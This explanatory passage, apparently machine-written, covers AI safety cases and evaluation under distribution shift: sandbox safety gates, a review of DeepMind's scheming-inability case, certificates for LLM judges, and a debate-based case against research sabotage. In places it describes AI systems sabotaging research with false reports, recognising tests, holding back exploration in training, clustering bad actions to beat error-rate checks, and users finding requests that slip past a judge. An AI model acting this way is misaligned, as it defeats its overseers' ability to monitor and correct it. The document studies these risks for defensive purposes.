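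The interval depends heavily on the assumption that the testers recorded every condition that affects behaviour. Suppose the agent can distinguish invented patient records from real ones, and the clinic tested it only on invented records. If the analyst lists "real records" as a condition, it applies to all of deployment and none of the tests, so the interval runs from 0% to 100%. If the analyst overlooks this condition, the calculation still gives 0.9% to 10.9%, and the true rate may lie outside that range.

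Zhao, Xu and colleagues tested a related method for deciding whether to change an agent that is already in use. Their agent ran commands in a bash sandbox, an isolated environment, and they defined harm as breaking a stated rule of the sandbox. They had records of 7,200 runs without a gate and wanted to predict the harm rate with a gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try something else. The records contained no refusals, so they couldn't show what the agent does after one. The researchers therefore restored saved copies of the sandbox from the moments when the gate would first have refused a command, and ran the agent onwards from there.

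| | First gate | Second gate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate would act | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate, from records alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, after rerunning the open cases | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate with the gate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

They had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show a harm rate of at most 25% and a success rate of at least 37%. The records alone were not enough to decide either case. With the reruns, they could approve the second gate and reject the first, and the live runs led to the same decisions. The predictions were close, but the live harm rate was slightly higher than predicted in all four such comparisons, so an analyst would be wise to add a margin to the predicted harm rate.

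Two of their other experiments show how easily older evidence stops applying. In one, an agent handed its work over to a second agent. The second agent's harm rate was 17.8% when tested from a clean start, but 11.5% in the actual handover. Testing it from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace gave about 11.9%. In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the model behind the agent. The new model reproduced none of 99 recorded runs, so replaying the old records could not show how it would behave. None of the agents in these experiments tried to evade oversight, and all came from a single family of models, so the close predictions may not carry over to an agent that recognises a test.

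### How safety cases define deployment

Developers combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because tests show that it lacks either the necessary stealth or enough awareness of its own situation. An argument from inability is meant to cover every situation, on the assumption that if a model can't do something even when testers get its best effort, it won't succeed in a new situation either.

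*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who worked on the case part-time for three months. The case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or under what oversight. They also could not tell whether the term included the rest of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The set of permitted targets was therefore undefined, so nobody could judge whether the tests were adequate.

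The reviewers also wanted to know how long the safety case would remain valid. It relies on the model lacking certain abilities, including awareness of its situation, which DeepMind is working to improve because it makes a model more useful. The reviewers recommend that such a case state which observations would invalidate it. They had little contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents, so some of the missing information may exist internally.

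A stricter approach is to define deployment as exactly the distribution that the developer tested. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do this for a judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs as safe or unsafe. Their certificate is an upper bound on how often the judge is wrong. Unlike the held-out bound from the beginning, it allows the developer to train and certify the judge on the same labelled cases. The price is a term for the length of the computer code that describes what the judge learned. If the code takes b bits, including a marker of its length, the judge's error R̂ on n cases and its true error R satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

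R̂ ln(R̂/R) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − R)) ≤ [b ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)]/n

whenever R is larger than R̂. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, Lamb and colleagues describe an adjustment that takes only 80 bits, or 91 with the length marker. If such a judge is wrong about 10% of 10,000 cases, the certificate limits its true error to about 14% at 95% confidence.

This certificate holds only while the model that the judge monitors, its instructions, its method of choosing words and the distribution of users' prompts all stay the same. After any deployment change that alters the certified distribution, the developer has to recompute the certificate using labelled cases from the new distribution, and until then the old one gives no protection. At the clinic, a new version of the agent or a new group of patients would be such a change. Users can also cause one if they learn which requests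 get past the judge and send more of them.

### Training that continues during deployment

Some safety arguments accept that the distribution will change and rely on correcting the system as it does. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. In debate training, AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, a model that simulates human judgement decides the outcome, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The argument has four parts:

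1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays below a limit ε during deployment.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third part deals with distribution shift. The developers keep running debates on the system's answers and actions during deployment, and regularly retrain it on the results. If new situations make the system less honest, the same rewards that worked in training push it back toward honesty.

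Like the correction of prediction sets at the clinic, this depends on the quality of the feedback. The verdict of a debate replaces the true outcome, so a false answer that wins its debate earns a reward, just as the clinic counted a sick patient as correctly predicted when no doctor followed up. Buhl and colleagues treat systematic errors in human judgement as one of the hardest parts of the case. They also have no reliable way to rule out that a system deliberately avoids exploring good strategies during training. They say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

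The fourth part turns an error rate into a limit on harm. The system works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then returns a research report, and the developers reset everything. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotaging a report takes at least Z bad actions and that the system is unlikely to take that many in one period.

The chance that a system with a low error rate succeeds at sabotage depends on whether its errors are independent. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per period, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one period. The expected number of bad actions per period is one. If they occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a period is about one in ten million. But a system that takes ten bad actions in every tenth period and none in the others has the same error rate and succeeds in 10%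 of periods. The safety case therefore also needs evidence about how errors cluster, which is harder to get than the average error rate.

### Limiting the damage instead of the shift

Buhl and colleagues base their use of continued training on a condition that Paul Christiano set out in 2021, that the setting be low-stakes, meaning that a few decisions can do only a little damage. If ρ is the most damage a single decision can do compared with the right one, and k is the number of decisions before the next retraining, then ρk must be small compared with everything at stake.

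The condition restricts the loss, but not which situations the system will meet or how it will behave in them. It allows any target distribution, even one where the system is wrong every time until the next retraining. Suppose the clinic's agent only books appointments, a wrong booking costs at most £20 to put right, and the clinic retrains the agent after every 500 bookings. The agent can then do at most £10,000 of damage before its first retraining.

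If training rewards exactly the right behaviour, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, is at most of the order of

ρk√T.

The loss per decision then shrinks as T grows. But the total loss over T decisions can't exceed ρT in any case, so, ignoring constants, the formula gives a lower limit only when √T is larger than k. For the booking agent, that means more than 250,000 bookings, or 2,500 if it were retrained after every 50. Until then, the clinic is protected because each mistake causes only a small loss, not because of the training.

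Ordering prescriptions doesn't meet the condition, because a single wrong dose can kill a patient. Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails in such high-stakes settings. Retraining comes too late if the first error is unacceptable, and a low error rate doesn't rule out disaster. They expect the most dangerous future systems will probably not meet the condition either. The clinic could meet it by requiring a pharmacist to approve every order, provided the pharmacist catches the dangerous ones.

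A cap on damage is a claim about deployment, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's disclosure shows that a configuration error can let actions inside a sandboxed test cause harm, even if its developers believe none can. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case give an example from finance. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The incident involved no AI or deception, only one accepted change with access to a powerful system. An analyst who relies on the low-stakes condition therefore has to check what the system can reach, how much it can do before someone stops it, and whether people can undo the result. Engineers can inspect network connections, spending limits and approval steps before deployment, without predicting which situations the system will meet.

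For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest that the system propose several candidate actions, which would be assessed through debates before it carried one out. The developers could then correct the system by training it on bad proposals that never took effect. Buhl and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, since the system would still carry out a bad action if the debate did not identify it as bad.
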